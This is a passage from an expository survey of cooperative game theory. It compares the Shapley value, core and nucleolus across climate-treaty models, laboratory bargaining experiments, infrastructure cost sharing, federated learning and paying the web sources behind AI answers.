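If a country's remaining share is 100 and rises by 1 a year, and the discount rate is 3%, the country bears a cost of 3 − 1 = 2 that year. Its discounted yearly costs add up to its original Shapley share. At any later date, its remaining discounted costs equal its Shapley share in a game that starts at that date, so recalculating the shares gives no country a reason to reopen the treaty.

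This property alone does not stop a group from leaving. Benchekroun and Taherkhani (2013), in *Adaptation and the Allocation of Pollution Reduction Costs*, note that if damage is proportional to the stock of pollution and abatement costs are quadratic, the game is convex, so the Shapley value is in the core. A game that starts at a later date has the same form, so in this model no group gains by leaving later either.

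Benchekroun and Taherkhani also found that when a country protects itself against pollution, for example by building sea walls, its own Shapley costs fall but everyone else's rise. In the three-country treaty, if country 3's protection reduced the value it gets from a unit of abatement from 3 to 2, country 1's Shapley payoff would fall from 12.92 to 9.67, because country 3 would have less reason to abate or to pay others to do so. Even when every country's marginal damage falls by the same amount, some can end up worse off, and those with the highest damage are most at risk.

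### Permits under the Shapley value, the nucleolus and other rules

Van Steenberghe applies the backward method of Germain and his co-authors to tradable permits, with a discount rate of 1% a year. The total number of permits equals the efficient level of emissions, so once regions can trade, the initial allocation determines only who pays whom.

Giving every region equal carbon permits per person fails the core test, because 26 of the 62 coalitions smaller than the grand coalition would do better by leaving. For 2000–2010, each region would get permits for 1.05 tonnes of carbon per person per year. Compared with a decade without the treaty, the United States would lose $522 billion and the former Soviet Union $323 billion, while the rest of the world would gain $1,011 billion.

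Van Steenberghe then looks for the allocation closest to equal permits per head that satisfies every coalition. It gives the United States 3.92 tonnes per person, nearly four times the equal share, and China 0.74. Permits in proportion to 1990 emissions instead give too little to China and the rest of the world, whose emissions are growing fastest.

Checking only that no single region loses would sometimes miss a group of regions that could do better on its own. Under a rule that favours regions with low income per head, adding conditions to prevent this changes China's permits in the 2090s by as much as 28%.

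The nucleolus and the Shapley value both give every coalition at least as much as it could get on its own, without adjustment. The table shows each region's annual permits per person for 2090–2100, in tonnes of carbon, with its gain in billions of 1995 dollars in parentheses.

| Region | Equal per head, adjusted | By 1990 emissions, adjusted | Nucleolus | Shapley value | Chander–Tulkens (approximate) |
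|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.34 (0) | 5.32 (195) | 5.12 (150) | 4.98 (124) | 4.8 (90) |
| Japan | 1.41 (62) | 1.99 (110) | 1.43 (58) | 1.26 (47) | 1.3 (45) |
| European Union | 1.41 (155) | 1.57 (197) | 1.20 (96) | 1.12 (77) | 1.1 (80) |
| China | 1.41 (343) | 1.25 (181) | 1.26 (191) | 1.23 (162) | 1.1 (50) |
| Former Soviet Union | 2.33 (2) | 2.82 (122) | 2.64 (73) | 2.59 (64) | 2.4 (20) |
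| Rest of the world | 1.41 (236) | 1.36 (0) | 1.41 (231) | 1.44 (323) | 1.5 (510) |

The last column approximates the Chander–Tulkens division, which Van Steenberghe did not compute. It shares the same total gain, about $800 billion, in proportion to each region's marginal damage, using his damage parameters and his forecasts of output for the following decade. His figures for coalition gains imply the worth of every coalition, and this division gives each one at least that much.

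Such different divisions can all be in the core because any group that leaves without the rest of the world could secure little. Even together, the other five regions could secure only $66 billion of the $800 billion.

The nucleolus gives each of the other five regions about half of its marginal contribution to the grand coalition and leaves the remainder to the rest of the world. For example, China adds $378 billion by joining last and receives $191 billion. Compared with the nucleolus, the Shapley value shifts about $90 billion from the other five to the rest of the world. The Chander–Tulkens rule shifts much more, because nearly two thirds of marginal damage falls on the rest of the world.

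China does well under the Shapley value because its abatement is cheap and the other regions need it. The Chander–Tulkens rule reimburses China for most of that abatement but gives it little of the surplus, since its damages are a small part of the world total. Van Steenberghe suggests that the Shapley value favours regions with low marginal abatement and damage costs. His results fit this for abatement costs, but the region with by far the highest damage, the rest of the world, gains the most.

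Differences in permits look much smaller than differences in money. The largest gap between the nucleolus and the Shapley value is 13%, for Japan. The rest of the world gets only 0.03 tonnes more per person under the Shapley value, but that adds up to about 0.2 billion tonnes across its 6.6 billion people.

Political limits on permits could change the treaty's emissions target. Coenen (2003), in *Welfare maximizing emission permit allocations under constraints*, considers a ban on giving any region fewer than zero permits or more than it would emit without a climate policy. If such a limit binds, allocating permits can no longer provide all the necessary compensation, and the best available target is no longer the efficient one. Equal permits per head would have broken the upper limit in 2000–2010, since China's share of 1.05 tonnes exceeded its forecast emissions of 0.85. None of the allocations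 in the table breaks either limit.

### Single departures in the same models

Bréchet and his co-authors also tested internal stability, which assumes that the remaining members stay together when one leaves. Under this test the result for the grand coalition reverses, because the six regions' payoffs from each leaving on its own add up to more than they earn together under the treaty. No payment rule can therefore keep all of them in.

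Smaller coalitions can be stable, but most of them need payments. Of the 57 coalitions with at least two members, only 8 are internally stable without payments in the original model and 7 in the updated one. The scheme of Eyckmans and Finus, which first pays each member what it could get by leaving, raises these numbers to 43 and 46. It can stabilise no coalition of five regions in the original model and only one in the updated model, which contains every region except the European Union.

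Bréchet and colleagues recommend against aiming for small, internally stable coalitions because such coalitions achieve much less than the grand coalition. That is a good reason to prefer a worldwide treaty, but it doesn't show that the treaty would hold. In this model, the treaty fails if the other members would go on cooperating after one leaves.

Botteon and Carraro (1997), in *Environmental Coalitions with Heterogeneous Countries*, compare the Shapley value with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the members' gains over having no agreement. They study five regions (Japan, North America, the European Union, Eastern Europe with Russia, and India with China) and require coalitions to be both internally and externally stable.

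Under the Shapley value, one coalition is stable: North America, Eastern Europe with Russia, and India with China. Under Nash bargaining, three are:

- North America, and India with China
- the European Union, and India with China
- Japan, Eastern Europe with Russia, and India with China

All five regions have lower costs under the Shapley coalition than under any of the other three, and world emissions are 7% to 9% lower. The Shapley coalition could also use part of its gain to pay the two outsiders to join, and all five would then stay. Under Nash bargaining, this works only if at least one region commits to cooperating.

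Members who use Nash bargaining also choose their emissions to maximise the product of their gains, so the two rules differ in how much the coalition abates as well as in who receives what. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of dividing the gain differently.

India and China appear in every stable coalition because of how the model measures damage. Botteon and Carraro take their estimates from a 1994 study that counts deaths at $349,000 each in every region, which gives the most populous region the highest damage. They acknowledge that the two governments probably perceived much less damage, so the model is a poor guide to which countries would have led a real negotiation.

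Other studies also find that the standard rules have trouble keeping a member from leaving alone. In a numerical exercise in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, Colmer (2011) finds that the Shapley value, Nash bargaining and Chander–Tulkens payments all fail where a rule based on what each member would get by leaving improves participation.

### Other damages, discount rates and regions

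Bréchet and colleagues raised the exponent of the damage function by 50% in every region, which tripled the world's gain from cooperation. The Chander–Tulkens payments still satisfied every coalition, and the Eyckmans–Finus scheme could still stabilise the five regions other than the European Union. But the scheme could no longer stabilise six other coalitions that it could stabilise before. Greater damage also makes it more valuable to stay out while others cooperate.

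They also halved the rate at which China's economy reduces its carbon intensity. This change raised China's emissions in 2100 without a climate policy by 60%, but it raised the world's gain from cooperation by only about 1%, and the same two results held.

The evidence on discounting is less direct. Van Steenberghe uses a discount rate of 1% a year for all regions, while CWS uses 1.5% for developed regions and 3% for developing ones. Both models have allocations in the gamma-core, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the discount rate. In *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (2011), Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues vary discounting, damages and the weights on regions' welfare within one model, WITCH. They find that no payments can make the grand coalition internally stable, although some smaller coalitions can hold.

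Botteon and Carraro's result that at most three regions cooperate is much more fragile, because it depends on carbon leakage, the increase in outsiders' emissions when a coalition cuts its own. They first assume leakage of 1% for Japan, 7% for North America and the European Union, and 15% for the other two regions. If Japan's leakage is 5% instead, coalitions of four become stable. If the European Union's leakage also rises to 15%, all five regions cooperate under both payment rules. Leakage weakens small coalitions because many outsiders offset their cuts, but it also makes leaving a large coalition less rewarding.

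None of these tests divides the rest of the world into separate countries. The gamma-core result is more likely to hold under such a division, because Helm's theorem guarantees a core allocation for any number of countries, at least when the treaty covers a single period. The coalition of five regions is less likely to remain internally stable, because it includes the rest of the world, and each country there could consider leaving on its own while the others kept cutting emissions.

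## Laboratory experiments on dividing joint gains

The climate models assume that a region stays as long as the treaty pays it more than it could get by leaving. People may turn down such payments, or settle on divisions that neither rule recommends. Some experimenters let participants bargain over their own pay, some ask judges to divide other people's earnings, and some set the terms in advance and observe who joins. The results can differ, because judges may consider a division fair even though it would drive away members who could do better elsewhere.

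### Bargaining with a wide, narrow or empty core

Leng, in *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, had 630 students in Nanjing play three-person games for 30 periods. All three players together earn 150 points and a player alone earns nothing. The players exchange offers for up to 200 seconds, and a pair can settle without the third player. The games differ in what the pairs can earn. Four of the eight games were:

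| Pairs AB, AC and BC earn | Core | Shapley value | All three cooperate | Average division when they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140, 100, 90 | Empty | (60, 55, 35) | 14% | (57.0, 53.9, 38.9) |
| 130, 90, 80 | Only (70, 60, 20) | (60, 55, 35) | 43% | (65.6, 60.6, 23.8) |
| 130, 80, 60 | Many allocations, all unequal | (65, 55, 30) | 76% | (69.0, 65.7, 14.5) |
| 90, 50, 40 | Many, including (50, 50, 50) | (60, 55, 35) | 90% | (50.9, 50.6, 48.5) |

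The Shapley value predicts these divisions badly. It gives player C 35 points in three of the four games, but C's average payment in those games ranged from about 24 to about 48. When the equal split was in the core, players accepted it more often than any other offer, although the Shapley value was in the core too.

When the pairs could earn 130, 90 and 80, fewer than half the groups ended with all three players cooperating, even though a core allocation existed. The only stable division in this game pays each pair exactly what it could earn without the third player, so if C asks for one point more, A and B do better without C. C averaged only 16 points, including the periods when C was left out.

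Cooperation was also rarer when the core was further from equality. In a variant where the pairs earn 130, 110 and 60, the only core allocation is (90, 40, 20), and all three players cooperated 25% of the time. When they did, they divided the points (77, 43, 29) on average, and (85, 39, 26) in the last 15 periods, so experience moved them towards the core and away from the equal split.

Shinoda and Funaki (2025) also let groups of three bargain freely over who would cooperate and how to divide the gain. Groups were much more likely to form the grand coalition when the core was nonempty, and the resulting divisions were often in the core. Most of the others were in the equal division core, a larger set that goes back to Reinhard Selten. It contains the allocations for which no coalition could make all its members better off by splitting its worth *equally*. The Shapley value of the three firms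 that earn 94 together meets this weaker condition. Firms 2 and 3 could leave and take 33 each, but firm 3 already receives 40.5. It would leave only for an unequal split, which people may be slower to propose.

### Bargaining with the same partners

In *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (2008), John Nash proposed a different procedure, in which a player cooperates by accepting another player as its agent. Nagel, Nash and colleagues tested this in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (2012) with groups of three people who played the same game 40 times. In each round, the players could transfer their power to one member of the group, who then divided the coalition's earnings and could keep any amount.

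In single rounds, a strong player who became the agent often chose a division close to the Shapley value or the nucleolus. Over all 40 rounds, however, the players' totals differed little, and equal division was the best prediction for about 80% of groups. Players voted out greedy agents and responded to aggressive demands in kind.

A strong player who takes a large share now risks losing the agency later, so even a selfish player has a reason to be generous. These results therefore do not by themselves show a taste for equality. Partners in a long joint venture have a similar incentive, which is absent when partners divide a single payment and part.

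*Unstructured Bargaining Experiment on Three-person Cooperative Games* (2020) uses the ten games of Nagel and colleagues, half of which have a nonempty core, but replaces the agent with free negotiation. Participants can propose either a two-person coalition or the grand coalition. Researchers can therefore study the same coalition worths without a procedure that gives every player a turn in power.

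### One indispensable player

The core and the Shapley value give very different payoffs in the glove market, in which one player is indispensable. In *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, Murnighan and Roth (1977) had groups of three play a game of this type, with a monopolist and two weaker players. They compared six conditions that varied what the players knew and whether they could send messages.

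The monopolist's payoff differed greatly between conditions. Neither rule can explain this, because both depend only on the coalitions' worths, which were the same in every condition. Messages may have helped the weaker players act together, but they can also help a monopolist play one off against the other.

Murnighan and Roth repeated the game in 1978 with 7 to 12 players. Group size hardly mattered within that range, but the monopolists earned considerably more than in the three-player game. The Shapley value predicts this pattern, since it gives the monopolist 67% with two potential partners, 86% with six and 92% with eleven. The core gives the monopolist 100% in every case.

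Shapley argued that the crowded side should be paid something because its members could agree to hold back their gloves. Yan, Friedman and Munro (2016), in *An experiment on a core controversy*, tested this in markets where the core gives the whole surplus to the buyers if there is one extra seller, and to the sellers if there is one extra buyer. They tried several sets of trading rules and found that successful collusion was fairly rare and became rarer over time. This weakens Shapley's argument as a prediction about markets, but not as a view of what the crowded side deserves.

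Equal division matters in balanced markets too. In *Decentralized Matching with Transfers*, He, Wu and colleagues (2024) had participants on two sides of a market choose partners and divide what each pair earned. Both the matches and the total surplus depended on whether equal splits within the pairs were in the core, although standard theory predicts that the efficient matches will form either way. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that most accepted proposals were equal splits when those splits were in the core, and that equal splits were less common otherwise. So participants did not insist on equal splits regardless of their alternatives.

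### Bargaining without a stable division

When the core is empty, people often form a smaller group and divide its earnings equally. Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2025), in *Equal division among the few*, studied a symmetric three-person game with an empty core, which participants played repeatedly in newly drawn groups. More than 86% of the coalitions that formed were pairs. Their members usually split the earnings equally, increasingly so as the experiment went on, but this preference for equal shares did not benefit the player left out.

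In *The dynamics of coalition formation*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2016) let three people bargain under majority rule and make moves whenever they liked. Pairs often agreed to split the money between themselves, but these agreements tended to break down. The equal split among all three was the most stable. The core is empty in this game, so it cannot explain why that split lasted longer. One possible reason is that a player who abandons it for a larger share may be left out next.

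### What impartial judges choose

Bargainers may accept an unequal division because they fear being left out, not because they think it is right. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) removed this motive by asking people whose own pay was unaffected to divide money among three others.

Each judge made one decision for each of seven lists of coalition worths. In one treatment, the three recipients had earned items in a quiz, and the values of combinations of these items determined the worths. In the second, the recipients were assigned items at random. In both, one randomly chosen decision determined what the recipients received. In the third, the recipients were imaginary musicians. Each treatment had six sessions.

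Nearly all the judges in the quiz treatment chose equal shares when the worths were symmetric, but many of them chose unequal shares when the worths were not. Their average choices were consistent with symmetry and additivity, two of the axioms behind the Shapley value, but clearly violated the null-player axiom, because a recipient who added nothing to any coalition still received money.

In these games, an efficient rule that satisfies symmetry and additivity must be a weighted combination of the equal split and the Shapley value. De Clippel and Rozen estimated a weight of about 37% on the Shapley value, and that weight alone explained more than 97% of the variation in average choices. With this weight, a recipient who contributes nothing gets 21% of the total. The weight was very similar when the items were random, and about 50% higher for the musicians.

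The musicians can earn $900 as a trio. As duos, musicians 1 and 2 can earn $800, musicians 1 and 3 can earn $600, and musicians 2 and 3 can earn $400. None of them can perform alone. The estimated weights imply the following divisions:

| Division of the $900 | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 | Musicians 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 300 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 37% weight on the Shapley value | 337 | 300 | 263 | 637 |
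| 55% weight on the Shapley value | 355 | 300 | 245 | 655 |
| Shapley value | 400 | 300 | 200 | 700 |
| Core | 500 | 300 | 100 | 800 |

If the trio divided its earnings as the judges did, musicians 1 and 2 would together receive about $150 less than they could earn as a duo. The Shapley value would reduce the shortfall to $100, and only the core allocation would remove it. A division that outsiders consider fair can therefore be even less stable than the Shapley value.

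Judges also varied around these averages. Some split equally whenever they could, while others gave much more weight to contributions. Still, de Clippel and Rozen found that a mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value described 93% of the judges in the quiz treatment better than either the nucleolus or another egalitarian rule did.

The weight of 37% may not apply to games in which players can earn something on their own. Two crowdsourced experiments, with 75 and 74 participants, varied these solo earnings. Participants gave them much more weight than the Shapley value does, and their choices violated additivity and the null-player axiom. People may use solo earnings as a simple measure of what someone brings to the group. If so, they would tend to underpay a partner like firm 3, which earns only 20 alone but provides most of the gain from cooperation.

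### Procedures that should lead to the Shapley value

Bargainers in a free negotiation have no particular reason to arrive at the Shapley value, but some procedures give them one, at least in theory. In Eyal Winter's demand procedure of 1994, players take turns committing to the payment they want for joining a coalition, and a coalition forms if its worth covers its members' demands. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, a randomly chosen proposer offers a complete division.

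Michela Chessa, Nobuyuki Hanaki and their co-authors compared Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure with Winter's in *An experiment on the Nash program* (2023). Hart and Mas-Colell's was better at getting participants to cooperate and realise the full gain, while Winter's produced payments that better reflected the players' bargaining power when the grand coalition formed.

The difference probably arises because separate demands can add up to more than the sum available, while a proposer divides only that sum. If the three firms demanded 35, 30 and 40, they would need 105 and have only 94. But a player who names a demand has to think about its own contribution, while a proposer can offer equal shares and expect the others to agree.

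Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues also compared three versions of Winter's procedure. The grand coalition formed about equally often in all three, and the payments were about equally close to the Shapley value. This suggests that small changes in the rules matter little, but the difference between making demands and making offers is larger. Two procedures with the same expected payments in theory can differ in how often people reach an agreement.

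### Whether people join

In the experiments described so far, participants could exclude one another. In a public-goods experiment, outsiders benefit from what the members contribute, so participants are tempted to stay out.

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let participants decide whether to join a coalition whose terms they knew. When members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole, few joined, which agrees with the pessimistic theory of Carraro, Siniscalco and Barrett. Coalitions that required less of their members did not attract more of them, although theory predicts that they would.

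More people joined, and members contributed more, under another arrangement, in which each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on everyone. No member could be forced to give more than they had proposed, which may have made joining feel safe. People evidently cared about how the terms were set as well as the terms themselves. Payments set by an outside expert's formula might therefore attract fewer members than the same payments negotiated by the members.

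Burger and Kolstad, in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, found that people contributed more when they could form a coalition. Coalitions also grew when the public good was worth more, contrary to a central result of the theory. This is encouraging for treaties with a lot to gain, which Barrett had suggested are the hardest to sustain. People contributed less when the return was uncertain.

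These experiments test commitments to contribute, not side payments among unequal members. *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision* (McGinty, Milam and Gelves, 2012) studied side payments using a rule like Eyckmans and Finus's, which first gives each member what it could get by leaving and then divides the remainder. In theory, any positive share of the remainder is enough to keep a member. Leng's experiment gives reason to doubt this, because students cooperated much less often when the stable division gave no pair more than it could earn on its own. That game had no free riding, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a sponsor using such a rule would be wise to give members more than the bare minimum.

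### From students to real coalitions

Equal division appears in nearly all these experiments, but not always for the same reason. De Clippel and Rozen's judges had nothing to gain from it, so they must have considered it at least partly fair. Players in Nagel and colleagues' experiment needed the goodwill of partners they would meet again. Equal shares are also easy to propose and understand, which helps when time is short. These reasons matter most when the stronger players give up little by splitting equally. In Leng's games, the equal split prevailed when no pair could do better alone, but not when a pair could earn 130 of the 150 points.

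Communication does not reliably favour either side. In one experiment, an indispensable player bargained with the others by free-form chat and got more than they did, as the nucleolus predicts, but the gap was much smaller than predicted. Equal splits were common, and players often argued from fairness, which they could not have done on a screen that accepts only numbers.

The low stakes are a more serious limitation. A student who accepts 50 points instead of 60 gives up very little money, while a firm or a government may have to explain to people outside the talks why it gave up millions. That should weaken the pull towards equality, but negotiators who answer to others may also find an equal split easier to defend. Participants in the laboratory also know every coalition's worth, whereas the parties to a real negotiation can dispute it, and a weak party can always claim that its alternatives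 are better than they look.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria ran a few games on sharing the costs of a water project. Four early plays, two of them with real decision makers, ended outside the core. Players reached a core allocation in all three later plays described in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources*. In two of these, each player had received a consultant's report recommending a method to argue for. Seven plays are too few to separate the effect of the reports from chance, but professional experience did not guarantee a stable division.

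Equal division is also harder to define outside the laboratory. For three students, an equal split means a third each. Countries can divide a gain equally per country, per person or per unit of output, and each will favour the version that suits it.

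## The two rules in use: shared costs, shared data and shared models

Organisations that build something together usually have to divide the bill. Let c(S) be the lowest cost at which a group S could get the same service on its own. The group's worth is the amount its members save by acting together, which is the sum of their separate costs minus c(S). A division of the bill is in the core if no group S pays more than c(S). Since the payments must cover the whole bill, this is the same as requiring every group to pay at least the extra cost of including it.

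### Dams and runways

In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency, built dams that served navigation, flood control and power generation. Its staff had to decide how much of the cost to assign to each purpose. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Cost Allocation Problem* (Driessen, 1988) describes how they separated "direct" costs, traceable to one purpose, from joint costs. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) sets out the procedure for the first three dams and shows that even when the split of the joint costs changes a lot, each purpose's share of the total cost changes much less.

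The Shapley value did not exist yet, but the core condition did. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, trace it to Joseph Ransmeier's 1942 study of the TVA, which required that no purpose or group of purposes pay more than it would cost to serve separately. On Ransmeier's cost estimates, in millions of dollars, the Shapley value meets this requirement easily:

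| Purposes served | Cost if built for them alone | Shapley value charges |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 | 117.8 |
| Flood control | 140.8 | 100.8 |
| Power | 250.1 | 194.0 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301.6 | 218.6 |
| Navigation and power | 378.8 | 311.8 |
| Flood control and power | 367.4 | 294.8 |
| All three | 412.6 | 412.6 |

US agencies later adopted a related method for reservoirs, called separable costs–remaining benefits. Each purpose pays the amount it adds to the total cost when it joins last, and the purposes split the remaining cost in proportion to what each would still save after that payment. In this example, the shares are $117.5 million, $99.2 million and $196.0 million, each within $2 million of the Shapley value. Tijs and Driessen show in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* that, for some large classes of problems, methods of this kind give the same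 result as a rule from game theory.

One agency controlled all three purposes of a TVA dam, so none of them could actually leave the coalition. The core condition instead tested whether one purpose was subsidising another, for example whether electricity customers were subsidising shipping.

Airport charges have a simpler structure. Suppose three airlines need a short, a medium and a long runway, which would cost 12, 20 and 32 million a year. A group needs only the longest runway that any of its members uses. Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen proved in 1973 that the Shapley value then divides the cost of each section of runway equally among those who use it:

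| Section of runway | Cost | Short-runway airline | Medium-runway airline | Long-runway airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 32 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

Splitting the cost of each runway section equally among the aircraft that use it follows from Shapley's axioms, since those aircraft are interchangeable and additivity lets us sum the sections. To calculate the shares for a thousand aircraft, we only have to sort them by the runway length they need.

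The charges are also stable. An airline that joins a group saves the cost of the shorter of two runways, the one it needs and the longest one the group already needs. This saving can't fall as the group grows, because the group's longest runway never gets shorter. The savings game is therefore convex, so the Shapley value is in the core. The core also contains much harsher divisions, including one that charges the long-runway airline all 32 million. Littlechild and Owen were deriving a formula for landing fees, not describing a tariff in force.

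### Water in southern Sweden

In southern Sweden, municipalities used a rule that was neither of the two. They shared the cost of joint water supply by population. Young and colleagues tested this rule and several others on an expansion of supply planned for 1970–1980. The 18 municipalities could form 262,143 coalitions, so they combined them into six groups, named here after their main towns. Costs are in millions of kronor:

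| Group | Alone | By population | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ängelholm | 21.95 | 10.13 | 20.01 | 20.35 |
| Helsingborg | 17.08 | 21.00 | 10.71 | 12.06 |
| Kävlinge | 10.91 | 3.19 | 6.61 | 5.00 |
| Lund | 15.88 | 8.22 | 10.37 | 8.61 |
| Malmö | 20.81 | 34.22 | 16.94 | 18.32 |
| Trelleborg | 21.98 | 7.07 | 19.18 | 19.49 |
| Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund together | 27.26 | 32.41 | **27.69** | 25.67 |

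Under the population rule, Malmö would pay 13 million more than it would alone. Malmö and Helsingborg have large populations, but they own the two existing lake systems, so they need the others least. Ängelholm and Trelleborg are far from the lakes and would pay much less than the cost of connecting them.

The Shapley value falls just outside the core. Of the 62 groups that could break away, only the group of Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund would pay more than it would on its own, by 0.43 million. These three can save 16.6 million among themselves, two thirds of what all six save together. An overcharge of 1.6% might not be enough to make them build a separate waterworks. The reservoir method used in the United States would overcharge the same three by 2.5 million, because it is based on the extra cost of adding single members, not groups.

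Population had one practical advantage, which is that nobody could dispute the numbers. Costs of alternatives that nobody has built are only estimates.

The final bill is also uncertain. Young and colleagues added an overrun of 4 million kronor and found that the nucleolus would then charge Kävlinge less than before. The Shapley value would add 0.67 million to every group's bill. Overruns appear after the pipes are laid, when leaving is no longer a serious option, so dividing them sensibly may matter more than staying in the core. Young and colleagues favour a variant, the proportional nucleolus, which stays in the core whenever there is one and divides overruns in proportion to what each member saves.

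### Timber lorries

Forest companies can save on transport if a lorry that delivers one company's timber carries another's on the way back. Frisk, Göthe-Lundgren and colleagues (2010), in *Cost allocation in collaborative forest transportation*, calculated that better planning within each company would save about 5% and that collaboration would add another 9%.

Only the 9% is a gain from cooperation. Suppose a company spends 100 now, could cut that to 95 by itself, and is offered a place in the joint scheme for 96. The company would do better alone, but a core test would not detect this if it used current costs instead of the lowest costs each company could reach by itself.

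Frisk and colleagues proposed the Equal Profit Method, which looks for the core allocation with the most equal percentage savings. In the runway example it charges 6, 10 and 16 million, so every airline saves half. In the Swedish water case, equal percentage savings would charge Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund 33.9 million together, far more than the 27.3 million it would cost them on their own, so the method would have to give them a larger saving. The rule suits negotiators because "everyone saves half" is easier to explain than an average over the orders in which members could join. When companies share transport, the Shapley value is not guaranteed to be stable, because two companies may offer a third the same return load and so be substitutes for each other.

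A core allocation is of little use if no companies join the coalition, so *Incitements for transportation collaboration by cost allocation* (2018) uses the Shapley value, the nucleolus and the Equal Profit Method to design incentives for them to join.

### Revenue from a jointly trained model

In federated learning, organisations train a machine-learning model together without pooling their data. In the usual version, each trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a coordinator, which combines them. A coalition's worth is the performance of the model its members could train, or the revenue from it.

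Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, propose paying members by the least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. In one of their simulations, three medical units hold different facts about the same patients and predict heart disease. Profit is proportional to recall, the share of sick patients that the model detects:

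| | Demographics unit | General clinic | Cardiology unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.821 | 1.929 |
| Least core | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.464 | 0.857 |
| Shapley value | 0.179 | 0.250 | 0.429 | 0.857 |

Ni and colleagues prefer the least core because it gives more to the cardiology unit, whose data matter most. But if these numbers were earnings, neither rule could keep the units in the group. The three units would earn more than twice as much separately as together, so the core is empty. The least-core payments would be stable only with a fine of 0.357 for leaving, which is over 40% of the joint earnings.

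The solo figures are doubtful as retained payoffs, though, because three rival models sold to the same hospitals would each earn less than one model would without competition. The calculation omits this externality.

The same problem affects the second case, in which a cloud provider, a shop, a university and a bank train a model to detect network attacks. Ni and colleagues describe the cloud provider and the university as a powerful alliance because their joint model scores 0.70, but that is less than the sum of their separate scores, 0.49 and 0.46. The case does show why paying by volume of data is a poor rule, because it would give the cloud provider 48%, mostly for records that add little.

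Sometimes the best arrangement is not to cooperate. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, ran five experiments in which four participants with very different images trained classifiers. Training one model for all four produced on average 26.4% less surplus than the best arrangement. In three experiments the best arrangement was for everyone to train alone, and in the other two it was one pair and two singles. When every coalition split its surplus equally, three of the five experiments had no stable arrangement because at least one participant always preferred to move. Hasan's rule instead gives both members of each pair the same amount, positive or negative, when they are in the same coalition. It reached the best arrangement in all five experiments under the main cost assumptions, but lost up to 22.5% of the possible surplus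 when benefits were smaller relative to costs.

### Paying the sources of an AI answer

A company whose AI system answers questions from web pages could share the revenue with the pages' owners. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, propose using the least core to divide it. In their experiments, a group of pages is worth 1 if a language model can answer the question from those pages alone, and 0 otherwise. The core is then nonempty only if at least one page belongs to every group worth 1.

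When two pages contain the same fact and either is enough, the payments depend more on whether the company counts as a player than on which rule is used. If only the owners are players, the least core pays each of them half, which falls short by half of the 1 that each page could supposedly earn alone. But neither owner could take that 1 away by leaving, because the company would answer from the other page. If the company is also a player, this is the glove market again, with the company owning the only left glove, so each page's owner gets nothing in the core and one sixth under the Shapley value.

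### Too many coalitions to check

Each new member doubles the number of coalitions. One training run in Hasan's experiments took about 19 seconds. At that speed, one run per coalition would take two weeks with 16 members and about 640 years with 30.

Ni and colleagues reduce the number of training runs by building coalitions one member at a time. They stop extending a coalition when the newest member adds too little, or when the coalition already performs nearly as well as the full group. With 16 members, this cut the number of runs from 65,534 to 97, or to 71 with looser thresholds. The shortcut relies on diminishing returns. If three members' data are valuable only in combination, every pair looks worthless and the search stops before testing all three together.

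Random sampling works better for the Shapley value than for the core. The Shapley value is an average, so a rare coalition hardly affects it. If a member's contribution always lies between 0 and 1, 1,000 random orders of joining give a standard error of at most 0.016. The core depends on the worst-treated coalition, which a random sample may miss if that coalition is rare.

Harris and colleagues give an example of how much one rare group can matter. Suppose there are 32 pages, and the first 16 together answer the question. If the system that judges the answers wrongly believes that the last 16 also suffice, it is wrong about only one coalition in 65,537. Yet the smallest possible shortfall rises from 0 to 1/2, because two separate groups now claim the whole revenue. (The printed formula has "and" where the argument needs "or".)

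The opposite error, missing a real objection, is more dangerous for stability. Suppose the last 16 pages really do suffice. A random sample of 4,096 coalitions has only a 6% chance of including one that contains all of them but not all of the first 16. The payments could therefore give the owners of the last 16 pages nothing, and the sample would probably not show their objection. Theoretical guarantees for sampling have the same gap, because they cover only a chosen share of coalitions, such as 99%, and the group that would leave may be in the remaining 1%.

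Searching for objections is more efficient than sampling blindly. Harris and colleagues compute payments from a few coalitions, look for a group that gets too little, add it to the list and compute again. They compared this with a method that Tom Yan and Ariel Procaccia proposed in 2021, which samples 4,096 coalitions and needs 8,192 calls to a language model:

- On an existing set of questions with 32 documents each, a random search for objections matched the earlier method's shortfall of about 0.64 with a median of roughly 2,200 calls.
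- When a language model proposed the groups likely to object, 64 to 145 calls were enough, but shortfalls ranged from 0.51 to 0.80 across the two sets of questions.

The faster search concentrated the money on few documents. In some versions, it paid nothing to up to 47% of the documents that could answer the question on their own. The earlier method had the opposite problem, paying 72% of the irrelevant documents. Harris and colleagues also measured the shortfalls on random coalitions, excluding the worst 1% because a single error by the language model could otherwise dominate the result. Excluding them is a reasonable way to handle noise, but it also hides rare objections.

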